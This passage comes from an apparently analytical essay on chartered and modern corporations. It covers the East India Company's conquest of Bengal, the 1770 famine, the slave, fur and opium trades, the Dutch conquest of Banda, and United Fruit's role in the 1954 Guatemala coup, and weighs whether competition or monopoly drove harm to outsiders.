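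Some of these payments look more like extortion than bribery. In 1641 Charles I made the Company hand over pepper worth £63,283 on credit, and it recovered only about half the money. When the monarchy returned in 1660, the new government cancelled the Company's loans to the republic. The kings were selling the Company protection from interlopers whom they could license themselves, which resembles McChesney's account of politicians who make demands of firms.

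As the state became better at taxing and borrowing, it depended less on the Company's loans, and influence within Parliament became more important. By Bogart's figures, 57 members of Parliament represented Company interests in 1784, and 101, about 15% of the House of Commons, did so in 1805. They did not act as a single bloc; in 1790, 35 of them sided with the government and 25 with the opposition. But when the minister Charles James Fox proposed much tighter control of the Company in 1783, its directors and shareholders joined forces with the king, defeated the bill in the House of Lords and helped to bring down the government.

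The rescue of 1773 is harder to interpret. The Company had run out of money, and the government lent it £1.4 million and gave it privileges in the American tea trade that provoked the Boston Tea Party. Milestone Documents' *British Regulating Act* notes that members of Parliament with large stakes in the Company influenced the prime minister, Lord North. But North also had a fiscal reason to help. In 1770 customs duties on the Company's trade provided about 7.5% of government revenue, and since 1767 the Company had owed the state £400,000 a year from its Indian income. The Company repaid the loan by 1777. It also had to accept the first serious limits on its independence in return for the rescue, which suggests that it probably had not fully captured the government.

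### Weavers and famine in Bengal

Before the Company controlled Bengal, weavers there could sell to English, French, Dutch and Asian buyers. Once it controlled the province, its agents could restrict that choice. William Bolts, a former employee, wrote in *Considerations on India Affairs* (1772) that these agents forced weavers to sign contracts, flogged those who sold to others, and paid 15% to 40% less than the market price. Bolts was not a neutral witness, since the Company had deported him after he made a fortune in private trade. But the Company's own later regulations also restricted weavers who owed it cloth from working for other buyers.

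The Company's power over the weavers was a monopsony backed by force. The weavers were not strictly outsiders, since they sold to the Company, but they faced flogging if they refused, so they had hardly agreed to the terms.

The famine of 1769–70 harmed millions of people who had no dealings with the Company except as taxpayers. The rains failed in 1768 and again in 1769, and smallpox spread among the hungry. Company officials estimated at the time that a third of the population had died, which would mean about ten million people. The historian Rajat Datta puts the figure at about 1.2 million, and the demographer Tim Dyson considers ten million very unlikely. No reliable census existed, and villages could empty through flight as well as death.

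The Company made several decisions that could have worsened the famine that followed the drought. It had raised land revenue by about 30% within a few years of taking over tax collection. During the famine in 1770, its council in Calcutta raised taxes by a further 10%. The Company bought about 4,500 tonnes of rice for its army, and some of its employees cornered the local grain trade against orders. The council helped pay for free rice in several towns, but this relief was tiny compared with the need. The nawab's deputy shared some of the responsibility, since he still ran the civil administration and had advised the tax increase.

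Historians disagree about how much blame the Company deserves for the Bengal famine of 1770. *The Bengal Famine of 1770 and State Formation in Two Spaces* (2023) argues that the British caused it, but acknowledges that most scholars think the Company neither directly caused the famine nor did much to relieve it. The Environment & Society Portal attributes the famine to a combination of drought, bad harvests and British policy. Nobody can say how many people would have died under an independent nawab, who would also have sought tax revenue. The strongest criticism of the Company is that it collected revenue during the famine. It could do this harm only because of conquest, since a company that only bought cloth could not have taxed starving farmers.

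### Directors and employees

The Company's head office in London repeatedly opposed the conquests. During the negotiations with the French, the shareholder and former director Alexander Hume insisted that the Company wanted no conquests. In 1767 its secretary told the House of Commons that "it is commercial interest only we look for". Directors feared that governing and defending territory would cost more than the revenue it brought in. Their fear proved justified when the Company needed rescuing in 1773 and again in 1783. In 1793 the minister Henry Dundas said that its directors and shareholders had prospered while they were merchants and had never prospered since.

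Employees in India had different incentives. Their salaries were low, but the Company let them trade on their own account, and after Plassey they could also collect presents from rulers who wanted their support. Clive took about £234,000 after the battle. A parliamentary committee later estimated that employees in Bengal received more than £2 million in presents between 1757 and 1765.

Private trade could lead to war. Employees claimed that the Company's exemption from inland customs duties also covered their own goods, which let them undercut Indian merchants. In 1763 the nawab Mir Qasim, whom the Company had installed, abolished the duties for everyone. The Company's council in Calcutta, where several members traded privately, insisted that he tax Indian merchants again. The war that followed ended at the Battle of Buxar and led to the grant of Bengal's revenues to the Company.

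Economists would call this a principal-agent failure, with the shareholders and directors as principals and employees thousands of miles away as their agents. In *Contract Enforcement in the English East India Company*, Hejeebu (2005) finds that private trade and the threat of dismissal enforced these employment contracts, while salaries and recruits' bonds did little.

Plassey probably weakened that arrangement. Suppose an employee expects to make £500 a year from private trade for fifteen years. Dismissal would cost him up to £7,500, so he has a strong reason to obey. If a claimant to the throne then offers him £20,000 for his support, he can disobey London, lose his job and still go home much richer.

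Employees could also create debts for the Company in London. A man who wanted to send his fortune home could pay rupees into the treasury in Calcutta and receive a bill of exchange, which obliged the London office to pay him in sterling. London set limits on these bills in 1768 and 1769. Bowen (2009), in *The East India Company crisis of 1772*, explains that by the summer of 1771 people close to the Company had realised that employees in Bengal had far exceeded these limits, and were worried about its finances.

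The Company's employees used its soldiers and credit to enrich themselves, and it ended up with an empire that its directors had tried to avoid and often could not afford. It is therefore misleading to describe the Company as a single profit maximiser that took over India because conquest was profitable. In Korinek and Balwit's terms, the Company was directly as well as socially misaligned. Market selection did not correct the problem, because the state rescued the Company when it ran out of money.

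The division between London and India was not complete, however. Child had waged war on the Mughals from London in the 1680s. The directors who condemned conquest in the 1760s seem to have sincerely opposed any more of it, but they kept Bengal and the proceeds. Their shareholders did well at first, as the share price more than doubled between 1757 and 1769, to £276. Employees who came home rich also bought shares and voted in the Company's elections, so some of the agents became principals.

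### Why the conquest began in the 1750s

Historians usually explain the conquest by some combination of the monopoly at home, armed rivalry abroad, the break-up of the Mughal Empire and the distance between London and India. The monopoly had existed, with interruptions, since 1600, so it cannot explain why the Company started conquering Bengal in 1757. It was also most secure between 1709 and the 1740s, when the Company fought least. But the monopoly made conquest affordable, because forts and soldiers were expensive and an English rival without them could have sold Indian cloth more cheaply in London.

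Armed rivalry explains the timing better. Neither the English nor the French company wanted an empire, but each feared that the other would acquire one, so both hired soldiers and took sides in Indian wars. Competition pushed two reluctant firms towards force, much as a rival's low prices push the scrupulous owner in Shleifer's example towards child labour.

In an honours thesis based on the Company's records, Welsch objects that this rivalry cannot explain why the conquests began in Bengal, where the Company had hardly any army. She argues that the break-up of the empire left the Company's settlements facing very different regional conditions. Small wars in the south gave the Madras staff military experience, trade in the north helped pay for it, and the loss of Calcutta gave Madras an excuse to send its army to Bengal.

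The Company's earlier failure supports the emphasis on Mughal decline. In the 1680s it had a monopoly, royal backing and an aggressive governor, but it attacked the Mughal Empire when the empire was still strong, and lost. In 1757 it defeated the ruler of a single province, whose own bankers were plotting against him.

London couldn't prevent the conquest because it was too far away. By Roos's account, a letter took three months each way, so the directors usually learned of a war too late to stop it. Distance explains why employees in India made the decisions better than it explains when they chose war, since it had been a problem since 1600. Rivalry with the French and the weakness of Indian states seem to have been the main changes that led ambitious, badly supervised employees to build an empire.

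### Adam Smith and Edmund Burke

In *The Wealth of Nations* (1776), Adam Smith called exclusive trading companies nuisances in every respect, and thought that government by one was perhaps the worst kind any country could have. He saw a conflict between the East India Company's roles as ruler and merchant. A ruler gains when his country prospers, because he can collect more tax, while a merchant with a monopoly gains by buying the country's goods as cheaply as possible, even if that discourages people from producing them. Smith thought the Company's directors kept thinking like merchants after they had become rulers, and sacrificed a large, permanent revenue for small, temporary profits.

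Smith thought the employees' incentives were worse still. They hoped to make money quickly and leave, after which an earthquake could swallow the country without costing them anything. He blamed the system rather than their characters, and thought most people in their position would have behaved the same way. He also suggested that the employees' restrictions on the rice trade might have helped turn a shortage in Bengal into a famine. He thought the shareholders supervised the Company poorly because many bought shares for influence over appointments in India and cared little about how it governed.

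The politician Edmund Burke put more emphasis on accountability. Speaking for Fox's bill in 1783, he described the Company's charter as one "to establish monopoly, and to create power". He argued that anyone who holds power over other people holds it in trust for them. Parliament had granted the Company its power, so in his view Parliament had a duty to take it back when the Company abused it. Burke also complained that the Company's young officials took their fortunes to England, whereas earlier conquerors had settled in India and spent their wealth there. He said some of these officials then bought Company shares so they could vote to block investigations of what they had done.

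Burke later led the impeachment of Warren Hastings, the first governor-general of Bengal, for extortion and corruption. The trial in the House of Lords lasted from 1788 to 1795 and ended in acquittal. It shows how hard it was to hold one person responsible for events years earlier on another continent. Smith's account of the causes of the abuse is more precise, since it explains why replacing bad officials with better ones might change little.

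### How the state regained control

Parliament took 85 years to replace the Company's government of India, starting with the Regulating Act of 1773, which came with the rescue loan. The Act established Britain's ultimate authority over the Company's territories, created a governor-general with a council of four, and banned the most senior officials from trading privately or accepting presents. But the council could outvote the governor-general, Warren Hastings, and relations became so bad that in 1780 he fought a duel with one of its members.

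The India Act of 1784 set up a Board of Control, six government appointees who supervised the Company's policies. The directors still ran the trade and made most appointments. *The East India Company “Interest” and the English Government, 1783-4* (1937) observes that this system did not fundamentally change until 1858. The act also declared that conquest in India was contrary to the wishes and honour of the nation, but two governors-general, Richard Wellesley (between 1798 and 1805) and Lord Hastings (between 1813 and 1823), rapidly expanded the Company's territory. The state had a large say in choosing both men and shared responsibility for their actions, so we can't attribute the whole empire of 1833 to the ambitions of a business.

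Financial control was weak too. Under a 1793 agreement, the Company was supposed to pay the public £500,000 a year. In a later parliamentary debate reported in IANS's *A Company in crisis*, the politician Thomas Creevey complained that it had paid only once in nineteen years and had instead borrowed £1.5 million from the public.

The Charter Act of 1813 ended the Company's monopoly of trade with India. Manufacturers and merchants, led by those of Liverpool and Manchester, had organised 130 petitions for free trade. Olson's theory would not predict such a campaign from so many separate businesses, but they had grown rich enough for the government to take them seriously. Bogart thinks chance also played some part. An assassin killed the prime minister, Spencer Perceval, in May 1812, and after the election that followed only 28% of the Company's members of Parliament belonged to the governing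 side, down from 57%. Income from the Indian trade had also become less important to the Treasury. Tea from China was still a major source of customs revenue, and the Company kept its monopoly of the China trade for another twenty years.

In 1833 Parliament ended that monopoly and all of the Company's commercial business, which allowed private merchants to expand the opium trade. The Company continued to govern India and pay dividends out of Indian revenue. It lost control of India in 1858, after a huge rebellion that began among its Indian soldiers, and Parliament dissolved it in 1874.

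Free trade and political supervision solved different problems. Opening the market in 1813 gave British merchants access to India, but the Company kept its army and tax revenue, and it completed its defeat of the Marathas in 1818. The Board of Control gave ministers authority over the Company but did not protect Indians from ministers who wanted an empire. By the time Parliament took full control, Britain had its own imperial government to replace the Company.

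### The limits of one case

The Company's history shows that a corporation can acquire an empire even if its owners do not want one. It also shows that a secure monopoly does not always make a company more violent, and that competition does not always restrain it. The effect of competition depends on which outcome is considered. Rivalry for the charter drove up spending on politicians, and rivalry with the French led to war, but weavers suffered when the Company no longer had to compete for their cloth.

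It is much harder to say how much each cause contributed, because the French wars, the decline of the Mughals and the opportunities for private gain arrived within a few decades of each other, and we cannot observe the 1750s without one of them. The Company is also famous because its results were so extreme. Studying only the most successful conqueror can lead to the mistake Alchian warned against, which is to infer skill from survival.

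Bogart cites a count of 28 chartered companies in English foreign trade between 1555 and 1640, most of which had a monopoly over some region. None besides the East India Company came to rule a territory comparable to British India, so a monopoly charter was not enough to produce an empire. To find out what else mattered, we need to compare companies that faced different rivals.

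## Chartered companies with and without rivals

If competition made chartered companies dangerous, a company should have behaved worse after it gained rivals and better after it lost them. If monopoly made them dangerous, the opposite should be true. Several companies gained or lost rivals, and the Hudson's Bay Company faced rivals at some of its trading posts but not at others. These comparisons are weaker evidence than experiments would be, because governments opened trades to competition or closed them for reasons that could have changed the companies' behaviour anyway.

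### The slave trade after 1698

In 1672 Charles II gave the Royal African Company the sole right, among English subjects, to trade with West Africa for a thousand years. The Company bought gold and ivory there, but its main business was buying people and shipping them to the American colonies as slaves. In the 1680s it commonly seized the ships and cargoes of interlopers, the English traders who ignored its monopoly (Horrigan 2016, *Settling the Trade to Africa*). Many still got through. Company ships made almost 60% of British slaving voyages in the last quarter of the seventeenth century, and interlopers probably made most of the rest.

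The revolution of 1688 drove out the Company's most powerful patron, James II. In 1698 Parliament opened the trade to any English merchant who paid a 10% duty, which was meant to support the Company's forts on the African coast. The number of English slave ships then more than tripled, and the number of Africans they carried across the Atlantic rose by 154%. Even in their slackest years, 1703 and 1704, private merchants made more than twice as many voyages to the coast as the Company. Horrigan finds that the Company's own trade grew briefly after 1698, and that it sometimes shared ships with the private merchants. But by the early 1730s the Company had almost completely left the slave trade, and by 1750 it had collapsed.

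A monopolist usually sells less than competing firms would, because it can charge more when its goods are scarce. This hurts customers, and the planters complained that the Company delivered too few captives at too high a price. But a smaller trade in enslaved people means fewer victims. The private merchants had no reason to ship fewer captives, since another merchant would ship any they left behind.

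Growing demand in America could also explain the increase, since Europeans were buying more sugar and planters wanted more slaves to grow it. According to estimates in the Trans-Atlantic Slave Trade Database, which compiles voyage records, British ships took about 272,000 captives from Africa between 1676 and 1700 and about 411,000 between 1701 and 1725, an increase of 51%. The ships of all other nations took about 447,000 and then 678,000, an increase of 52%, although Parliament's Act did not apply to them.

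The jump straight after the Act was much larger, but England had been at war with France until 1697, so peace probably accounts for some of it. Demand may also have helped to cause the Act, since planters and would-be traders were among those who lobbied for it. Opening the trade clearly changed which English merchants carried the captives, and it probably let the trade grow faster than the indebted Company could have managed. It is less certain that the Act raised the total by much over several decades, because interlopers and foreign ships would have met part of the demand anyway.

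Competition also weakened the Company's control over its own staff. Its agents at the African forts could now sell captives or information to private ships. From 1700 the directors in London ordered the captains of their slave ships to watch these agents and report any who helped a rival.

### Beaver at three posts

The Hudson's Bay Company, which Charles II chartered in 1670, bought furs from Indigenous hunters at posts around Hudson Bay. Its main product was beaver, whose underfur European hatters made into felt. In the 1730s French traders began buying more furs inland from two of its posts, Fort Albany and York Factory. The Company remained the only European buyer of the furs that went to a third post, Churchill.

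Two economists, Carlos and Lewis (1993), in *Indians, the Beaver, and the Bay*, compared what happened to the beaver around the three posts. Nobody had counted the animals, so they combined the Company's records with a standard equation from ecology. Let X be the number of beavers in a region, K the largest number the land can support, and H the number that hunters take in a year. The change in the population over the year is

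ΔX = aX − bX² − H, where b = a/K.

Here a is the fastest rate at which the population can grow. The term bX² slows growth as the land fills up, and growth stops when X reaches K.

Suppose the land can support 100,000 beavers and a is 0.3. The population grows fastest at half that number, 50,000, when it adds 7,500 beavers a year. Hunters could take 7,500 every year without reducing the population, and ecologists call this number the maximum sustained yield. If the population drops to 25,000, it adds only 5,625 a year. If hunters still take 7,500 a year, the population will fall by 1,875 in the first year and by more each year after that.

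In a later account of the fur trade, Carlos and Lewis give the number of beaver pelts the two competitive posts received:

| Post | Years | Beaver pelts a year |
|---|---|---|
| Fort Albany | 1700–20 | About 19,000 |
| | 1720 to late 1740s | About 14,000 |
| | 1748–49 | Nearly 23,000 |
| | 1756 | Under 6,000 |
| | 1770 | 3,600 |
| York Factory | 1720s | About 35,000 |
| | 1730–31 | 55,600 |
| | Rest of the 1730s | About 31,000 |
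| | 1740–43 | 34,300 |
| | Rest of the 1740s | 25,000 |
| | 1750s | 18,000 |
| | 1760s | 15,500 |

Simulations suggest that the beaver population stayed close to the level that gives the maximum sustained yield until the 1730s, then fell to about half that level, or a quarter of what the land could support.

The prices hunters received link this decline to the French. Carlos and Lewis (2001), in *Agents of their Own Desires*, measured these prices by comparing the official value of the furs at York Factory with that of the European goods hunters got in return. In 1730 hunters brought in furs worth 47,656 prime beaver skins and received goods and gifts worth 33,734, or 71% as much. The figure stayed near 70% until the French arrived, and reached 115% in the early 1750s. A fur then bought about 64% more than before, so hunters had good reason to bring in more.

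European demand for fashionable furs could have caused the same decline without French traders, because the price of a beaver pelt in London rose from about 5 shillings in the 1710s to more than 12 in the 1750s. Churchill helps separate the two causes, since the Company sold furs from there in the same London market. *Property Rights, Competition and Depletion in the Eighteenth-Century Canadian Fur Trade* (Carlos and Lewis, 1999) found that rising European prices had little effect on what the Company paid hunters at Churchill, and that the beaver stock there held up. Carlos and Lewis's earlier paper had found some decline around Churchill too, but no overhunting.

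Self-interest is enough to explain the Company's behaviour. It would probably get the pelt of a beaver left alive near Churchill in a later year, whereas the pelt of one left alive near York might go to the French. Competition was not enough by itself, and Carlos and Lewis regard weak property rights as a crucial part of the explanation. Local custom generally barred outsiders from trapping furs for trade on another group's territory but let them kill beaver there for food, so a hunter who spared an animal couldn't count on finding it the next year.

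Stephen (2012), reviewing their later book on the subject in *Book Review*, objected that they assumed a predictable relationship between the furs the Company bought and the animals that hunters trapped. The objection matters most at York, where the Company could have bought fewer furs partly because hunters were selling to the French. Three posts are also a small sample, and the land around Churchill may have differed in other ways. Still, prices rose where the French competed and barely moved elsewhere, as they should if the explanation is right.

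Here competition led to harm without anyone pursuing power. The Company paid more for furs, and much of the harm fell on people who would have hunted in the region later.

### Violence between fur traders

The French and English companies had at times competed by force as well as by price. French forces captured Fort Albany in 1686, and the English did not get it back until 1693. The Treaty of Utrecht settled the ownership of the region in 1713, and for the next fifty years the two sides competed mostly by trade. *Review of Commerce by a Frozen Sea* (Hill, 2010) reports that there was also little violence between the Company and Indigenous people at its posts. Indigenous customers could easily have overwhelmed the 20 to 30 men at each post, but both they and the Company wanted to go on trading.

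After Britain conquered French Canada, merchants in Montreal took over the French trade, and many of them combined in the North West Company. Its rivalry with the Hudson's Bay Company was much more violent. *Clearing the Country* (Ott, 1997) describes how two North West Company employees, Peter Skene Ogden and Samuel Black, climbed into a Hudson's Bay Company fort, showed off their pistols and knives outside it, and terrorised the man in charge.

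The rivalry also drew Indigenous people into conflict with each other. The Montreal companies brought Iroquois and other eastern hunters with steel traps into the far west. Ball (1985), in *The Monopoly System of Wildlife Management*, reports that these hunters supplied a third of the beaver the North West Company got from its Athabasca department in the 1802–03 season. They had no stake in the future of the land. Around 1818, two men of the Carrier people, who guarded their hunting grounds strictly, killed an Iroquois hunter and his family as they slept.

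The worst clash between the companies grew out of a dispute over food. In 1812 Lord Selkirk, a large shareholder in the Hudson's Bay Company, founded a colony on the Red River, across the North West Company's supply route. Two years later the colony's governor banned exports of pemmican, the dried bison meat that fed the North West Company's canoe crews. On 19 June 1816 a party of Métis, people of mixed Indigenous and European descent, fought a group led by the next governor, Robert Semple, at Seven Oaks in what is now Winnipeg. Semple and about twenty of his men died. Selkirk then seized the North West Company's headquarters at Fort William with a force of hired former soldiers.

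The British government pressed the companies to merge, and they did so in 1821 under the Hudson's Bay Company's name. The merged company received exclusive trading rights for 21 years in the lands beyond its original charter, and the fighting between the two sides ended.

The sequence fits the competition hypothesis, but a lack of law may matter just as much. The two companies disputed who had the right to govern the Red River, and the nearest effective courts were far away in eastern Canada. The Métis also had their own claims to the land and were not simply acting for the North West Company. After 1713 the French and English had competed for furs for decades without a comparable battle, because a treaty had settled who owned what. The merger removed the rival and the dispute over authority at the same time, so we can't tell from it which caused the violence.

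### Conservation and the fur desert

George Simpson, who ran the merged company's operations in North America, set out to restore the beaver population. In 1822 he banned the purchase of summer pelts, which were of poor quality and often came from adults raising young. He also banned sales of steel traps except at frontier posts, where rivals would have sold them anyway. In 1826 the company limited the number of beaver pelts that posts could buy in fourteen districts.

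Ball concludes that the company managed animals responsibly wherever its monopoly was secure. Feit (2007) is more sceptical in *Myths of the Ecological Whitemen*. Local traders often ignored the limits because buying fewer furs reduced the profits they had to report, and Simpson's policies had little success until the second half of the century. The rules about young animals also relied on Indigenous hunters' knowledge of how to avoid trapping them.

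By the time the beaver recovered, demand for its fur had fallen. Hammond (1988), in *Any Ordinary Degree of System*, shows that the company had hoped to use conservation to dominate the beaver market, but the market collapsed between 1842 and 1847. The company then told its posts to collect other furs. Some of the later recovery may therefore have happened because hatters were switching to silk.

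Simpson's treatment of the Snake Country is better evidence that competition changed the company's behaviour. This region south and east of the Columbia River included parts of present-day Idaho, Oregon, Utah and Nevada. Britain and the United States had agreed in 1818 that citizens of both could trade west of the Rocky Mountains, and American trappers were approaching. From 1824 Simpson sent expeditions to kill so many beavers that the Americans would find nothing worth coming for. This "fur desert" would also protect the company's richer trade in New Caledonia, now part of British Columbia.

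Ogden, whom the company had hired after the merger, led most of the early expeditions. His men took 3,152 beavers in four months of the 1824–25 season. The next year they covered 650 miles of dry country and took only 1,425, and Ogden complained that he had wasted time he could have spent clearing better land of beaver. At one camp he wrote in his journal that "we have now ruined this quarter". His successor, John Work, recorded no beaver trapped between late October 1830 and early April 1831. Ott concludes that the policy nearly wiped out the region's beaver and kept American trappers out of the company's trade to the north.

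The same governor was thus restoring beaver in some districts and exterminating them in others, so it is hard to blame the extermination on his character. Feit finds that Simpson repeatedly ordered campaigns to strip areas where rivals traded or where the company might lose access for political reasons. Political risk alone could explain the stripping of the Snake Country, since the company expected Britain to give up the land south of the Columbia eventually and so had reason to take the beaver while it could. But the company also wanted the empty land as a barrier to protect its monopoly elsewhere, which makes sense only if there were competitors to keep out.

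### The price of having one buyer

Conservation under a monopoly often came at the hunters' expense. A sole buyer limits the harvest by offering hunters less for it, which benefits both the company and the beavers. Between 1730 and the early 1750s, French competition brought York Factory's hunters a large pay rise, while those at Churchill got very little of the increase in London prices.

After 1821 the merged company had no serious competitor for furs across most of its territory until the late 1840s. According to eCampusOntario's *Economies prior to the late 20th Century*, the company paid Indigenous suppliers in credit that they could spend only at the post where they had sold their furs. Cash would have let them look for better prices elsewhere. The company began paying them in cash only in the late nineteenth century, when the railway was bringing rival traders closer.

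Low prices did not always protect animals either. *Provisioning the HBC* (2012) argues that the company drove down what it paid Indigenous hunters for bison meat after 1821, yet this trade became an important factor in the destruction of the northern herds. The company had a clear reason to preserve beaver, which it sold, but it valued bison mainly as cheap food for its workers. The herds also crossed the American border, where the company's monopoly ended and American traders were buying bison robes in large numbers.

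The sea otter trade on the Pacific coast shows a harsher form of the same trade-off. British and American ships competed for otter skins from 1785, and Ball cites an estimate that American traders alone collected 48,000 between 1799 and 1802. The otters disappeared from the coast of British Columbia. In Alaska, the Russian-American Company used its monopoly to limit hunting, and some otters survived. But the company also forced Aleut men, who had no other employer, to hunt for it.

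### Opium after the monopoly

The East India Company's monopoly of British trade with China ended in April 1834. The Company had long controlled opium production in Bengal. It auctioned the opium in Calcutta to private merchants, who smuggled it into China, where it was illegal. This let the Company profit from opium without openly breaking Chinese law and risking its valuable tea trade.

Once the monopoly ended, private firms could trade in tea as well as opium. The largest was Jardine, Matheson & Co. Opium shipments to China rose from around 20,000 chests a year at the start of the 1830s to around 40,000 in 1838–39. Each chest held roughly 60 kilograms.

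Free trade does not account for the whole increase, since shipments had grown even faster before 1834, from only about 5,000 chests a year around 1820. Earlier competition helps to explain this growth. The Company used to restrict Bengal's opium output to keep the price high, but merchants in western India began exporting large amounts from Malwa, a region it did not fully control. The Company tried to suppress this trade, failed, and eventually expanded its own production to protect its income. As in the slave trade, a monopolist had limited a harmful product for profit, and rivals made that strategy unworkable. Growing Chinese demand must have contributed too.

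The end of the China monopoly had a clearer effect on politics. The Company's committee at Canton, the only port open to Western merchants, had handled disputes with Chinese officials and could discipline British traders. A British government representative replaced the committee in 1834, so a trade dispute could easily become a dispute between states. The private merchants also had less to lose from a confrontation than the Company did, and they hoped one would open more ports.

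In March 1839 the Chinese commissioner Lin Zexu confined the foreign merchants to their quarters in Canton and demanded their opium. Charles Elliot, the British representative, persuaded the British merchants to surrender about 20,000 chests by promising that his government would compensate them. His promise turned the smugglers' loss into a public debt of about £2 million. William Jardine, who had recently returned to London, met the foreign secretary, Lord Palmerston, and gave him charts and advice on the ships and troops a campaign would need. Britain won the war that followed and in 1842 forced China to open five ports, hand over Hong Kong and pay 21 million silver dollars, including 6 million for the destroyed opium.

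The merchants had no monopoly or army, but they got the state to fight for them. Their influence wasn't the only cause of the war. Elliot made his promise without permission from London, and British ministers had their own reasons to want access to Chinese markets and to punish what they saw as an insult. The government might have fought over something else even if the Company had kept its monopoly, although the Company had usually preferred to avoid trouble that could stop the tea ships.

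### Nutmeg and the Banda Islands

The Dutch East India Company's conquest of the Banda Islands, in what is now Indonesia, is evidence against the idea that monopoly keeps companies peaceful. The Dutch government created the company in 1602 by merging several smaller ones, whose rivalry was pushing up the prices they paid for spices in Asia. At the time, the Banda Islands were the world's only source of nutmeg and mace.

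The Dutch East India Company pressed Bandanese leaders to sign contracts that gave it the exclusive right to buy their nutmeg and mace. The islanders kept selling to English and Asian merchants, who often paid more and brought the rice and cloth the islands needed. In 1621 the company's governor-general, Jan Pieterszoon Coen, invaded with a large fleet. His men, who included Japanese mercenaries, executed more than forty Bandanese leaders. Most of the population, commonly estimated at around 15,000, died in the fighting, starved, fled or became slaves. Perhaps a thousand people remained on the islands.

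The company had to destroy a society to enforce the contracts and get what it had wanted from them. It then divided the land into plantations for Dutch settlers, who used enslaved workers and had to sell their whole crop to the company at fixed prices.

Coen used violence to create a monopoly on nutmeg, so his conquest of the Banda Islands is an extreme case of competition for the market. In Tullock's model, firms spend more on a contest when the prize is worth more, and this prize was unusually valuable because nutmeg grew nowhere else. Pepper grew in many parts of India and Southeast Asia, and the Dutch never controlled it in the same way. Geography may therefore explain the invasion better than the number of Coen's competitors does.

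English rivalry does not fully explain the timing of Coen's attack on the Bandanese. The English had supported some of the islanders against the Dutch, but in 1619 the two companies had agreed to share the spice trade. Coen disliked the agreement and attacked anyway. The Dutch directors had already called for the islands' subjugation, though Coen decided how to carry it out. We therefore cannot attribute the massacre to an employee who ignored his distant superiors, as we partly can with the East India Company's conquests in India.

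### Force, influence and harm to outsiders

The evidence on harm to outsiders mostly favours the competition hypothesis. Rivals expanded the slave trade and the opium trade, and they made it pointless for the Hudson's Bay Company to conserve beavers. In each case the harm grew with the volume of trade, and a monopolist had a selfish reason to limit that volume. The argument fails where a monopolist gains nothing from restraint, as with bison. It also leaves out the hunters and growers who had to sell to the monopolist, who usually did better when another buyer arrived. French competition was good for the hunters at York Factory in the 1740s but bad for those who came after them, and a single measure of harm would hide that difference.

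Whether companies used force depended less on how many were trading than on whether one could hope to exclude the rest. The French and English on Hudson Bay competed for decades with little bloodshed once a treaty had fixed their territories. The North West Company and the Hudson's Bay Company fought where authority was in dispute, and the Dutch killed thousands to secure a crop that one company could control. Existing monopolies also needed force to survive, as when the Royal African Company seized interlopers' ships. A merger or conquest can end this violence, but it also leaves nobody to check the winner.

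The cases are least informative about political influence. Chartered monopolies depended on the state to exist, so they had to keep its favour. Yet private merchants helped to open the African trade, and others helped to bring Britain into a war with China. These merchants, like the campaigners who ended the East India Company's Indian monopoly, did better than Olson's argument would predict. They may have succeeded because a few rich firms did much of the lobbying, or because ministers already wanted the same things. To say whether competition or monopoly produced more political influence, we would need to know what each side spent and what the government would have done without the lobbying.

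## Case records of modern corporations that hid harm or swayed governments

Courts can force a modern company to hand over its memos, and governments sometimes declassify their files. These records can show what managers knew when they made a decision, which is often impossible to establish for the chartered companies. Four well-documented cases involve a fruit company that dominated its trade, a chemical company with a famous brand, an oil company in a large international market and a carmaker with strong rivals.

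### United Fruit and the coup in Guatemala

By the early 1950s the United Fruit Company of Boston owned more than 550,000 acres of land in Guatemala and controlled nearly all of the country's railway. It still had 60% of the United States banana market in 1958, according to Time's *Corporations Banana Split*.

In 1952 Guatemala's elected president, Jacobo Árbenz, began to give landless farmworkers uncultivated land from large estates, including United Fruit's. In June 1954 the US Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) overthrew him by arming a small invasion force, bribing officers and broadcasting false news until the army made him resign. The new government gave United Fruit its land back.

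United Fruit had been campaigning against Guatemala's reforms for years. In The Wire's *Before Venezuela's Oil, There Were Guatemala's Bananas* (2026), the historian Aaron Coy Moulton writes that the company's lobbyists told Congress the reforms were part of a communist plot. In February 1949 a senator and a congressman attacked Guatemala's labour code in identical words, two days apart, and three other members repeated points from company memos. United Fruit also hired the publicist Edward Bernays, who gave American journalists material that portrayed Guatemala as a Soviet puppet.

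United Fruit lobbied for the coup in Guatemala, but that lobbying may not have caused it. The Foreign Service Journal (2004) reports that the CIA's director, Allen Dulles, and his brother John Foster Dulles, the secretary of state, both owned shares in United Fruit, but finds no proof that the company organised the coup or carried it out. José Manuel Fortuny, who had led Guatemala's communist party, said, "They would have overthrown us even if we had grown no bananas." The historian Piero Gleijeses concluded that American officials cared more about communism than about United Fruit. They feared that land reform would help communists to organise the peasants, and that neighbouring countries would copy it.

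These explanations are hard to separate because the company's propaganda was also about communism. It may have strengthened a fear officials would have had anyway.

The government's next move is also ambiguous. The *Modified Final Judgment* of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Louisiana records that the government filed an antitrust suit against United Fruit on 2 July 1954, five days after Árbenz resigned. In 1958 the company agreed to set up a competitor. A government that served United Fruit would hardly have sued the company, but The Wire reports that officials had paused the case during the operation and later used it to support their claim that the coup had nothing to do with bananas.

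Official reports counted at least four dozen deaths in Guatemala in the immediate aftermath of the 1954 coup, and local accounts suggest hundreds more. Military regimes then ruled the country for decades. The antitrust case weakened United Fruit's hold on the banana trade, but only after the company had recovered its land.

### Share prices after secret decisions

*Coups, Corporations, and Classified Information* (Dube, Kaplan and Naidu, 2011) examined whether shares in companies that stood to gain from American-backed coups rose when officials secretly approved the coups. Share prices should have risen if the news leaked and investors expected the coup to help the company.

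They studied Iran, Guatemala, Congo, Cuba and Chile, where governments had seized the property of publicly traded companies. They used official records to date 22 secret events, mostly decisions to approve, fund or cancel an operation. They then compared each company's share price over the following days with the price expected from wider market movements, and called the difference an abnormal return. They also measured each company's exposure, the value of its seized property divided by its total market value.

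An approval raised the share price by about 9% over four days and 13% over sixteen for a hypothetical company that had lost everything it owned. Prices fell when officials cancelled an operation. The effect disappeared when Dube and colleagues moved the dates 5 to 40 days forwards or backwards, and they found no effect on similar companies in the same industries.

In Guatemala, each approval raised the share price of a fully exposed company by 16.5% over four days. United Fruit's exposure was 14.8%, so its shares rose by about 0.165 × 0.148, or 2.4%. This added roughly $13 million to the company's value of about $531 million. The gain was about a sixth of what United Fruit had lost to land reform, and it came before the public knew of any decision.

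The news could have leaked through personal connections. Dube and colleagues describe Allen Dulles as a former director of United Fruit, and note that Thomas Cabot, a former State Department official, had run the company. Cabot's brother handled Latin American affairs at the department while the CIA was planning the coup. In Cuba, where American hostility was public knowledge, approvals had no effect on share prices.

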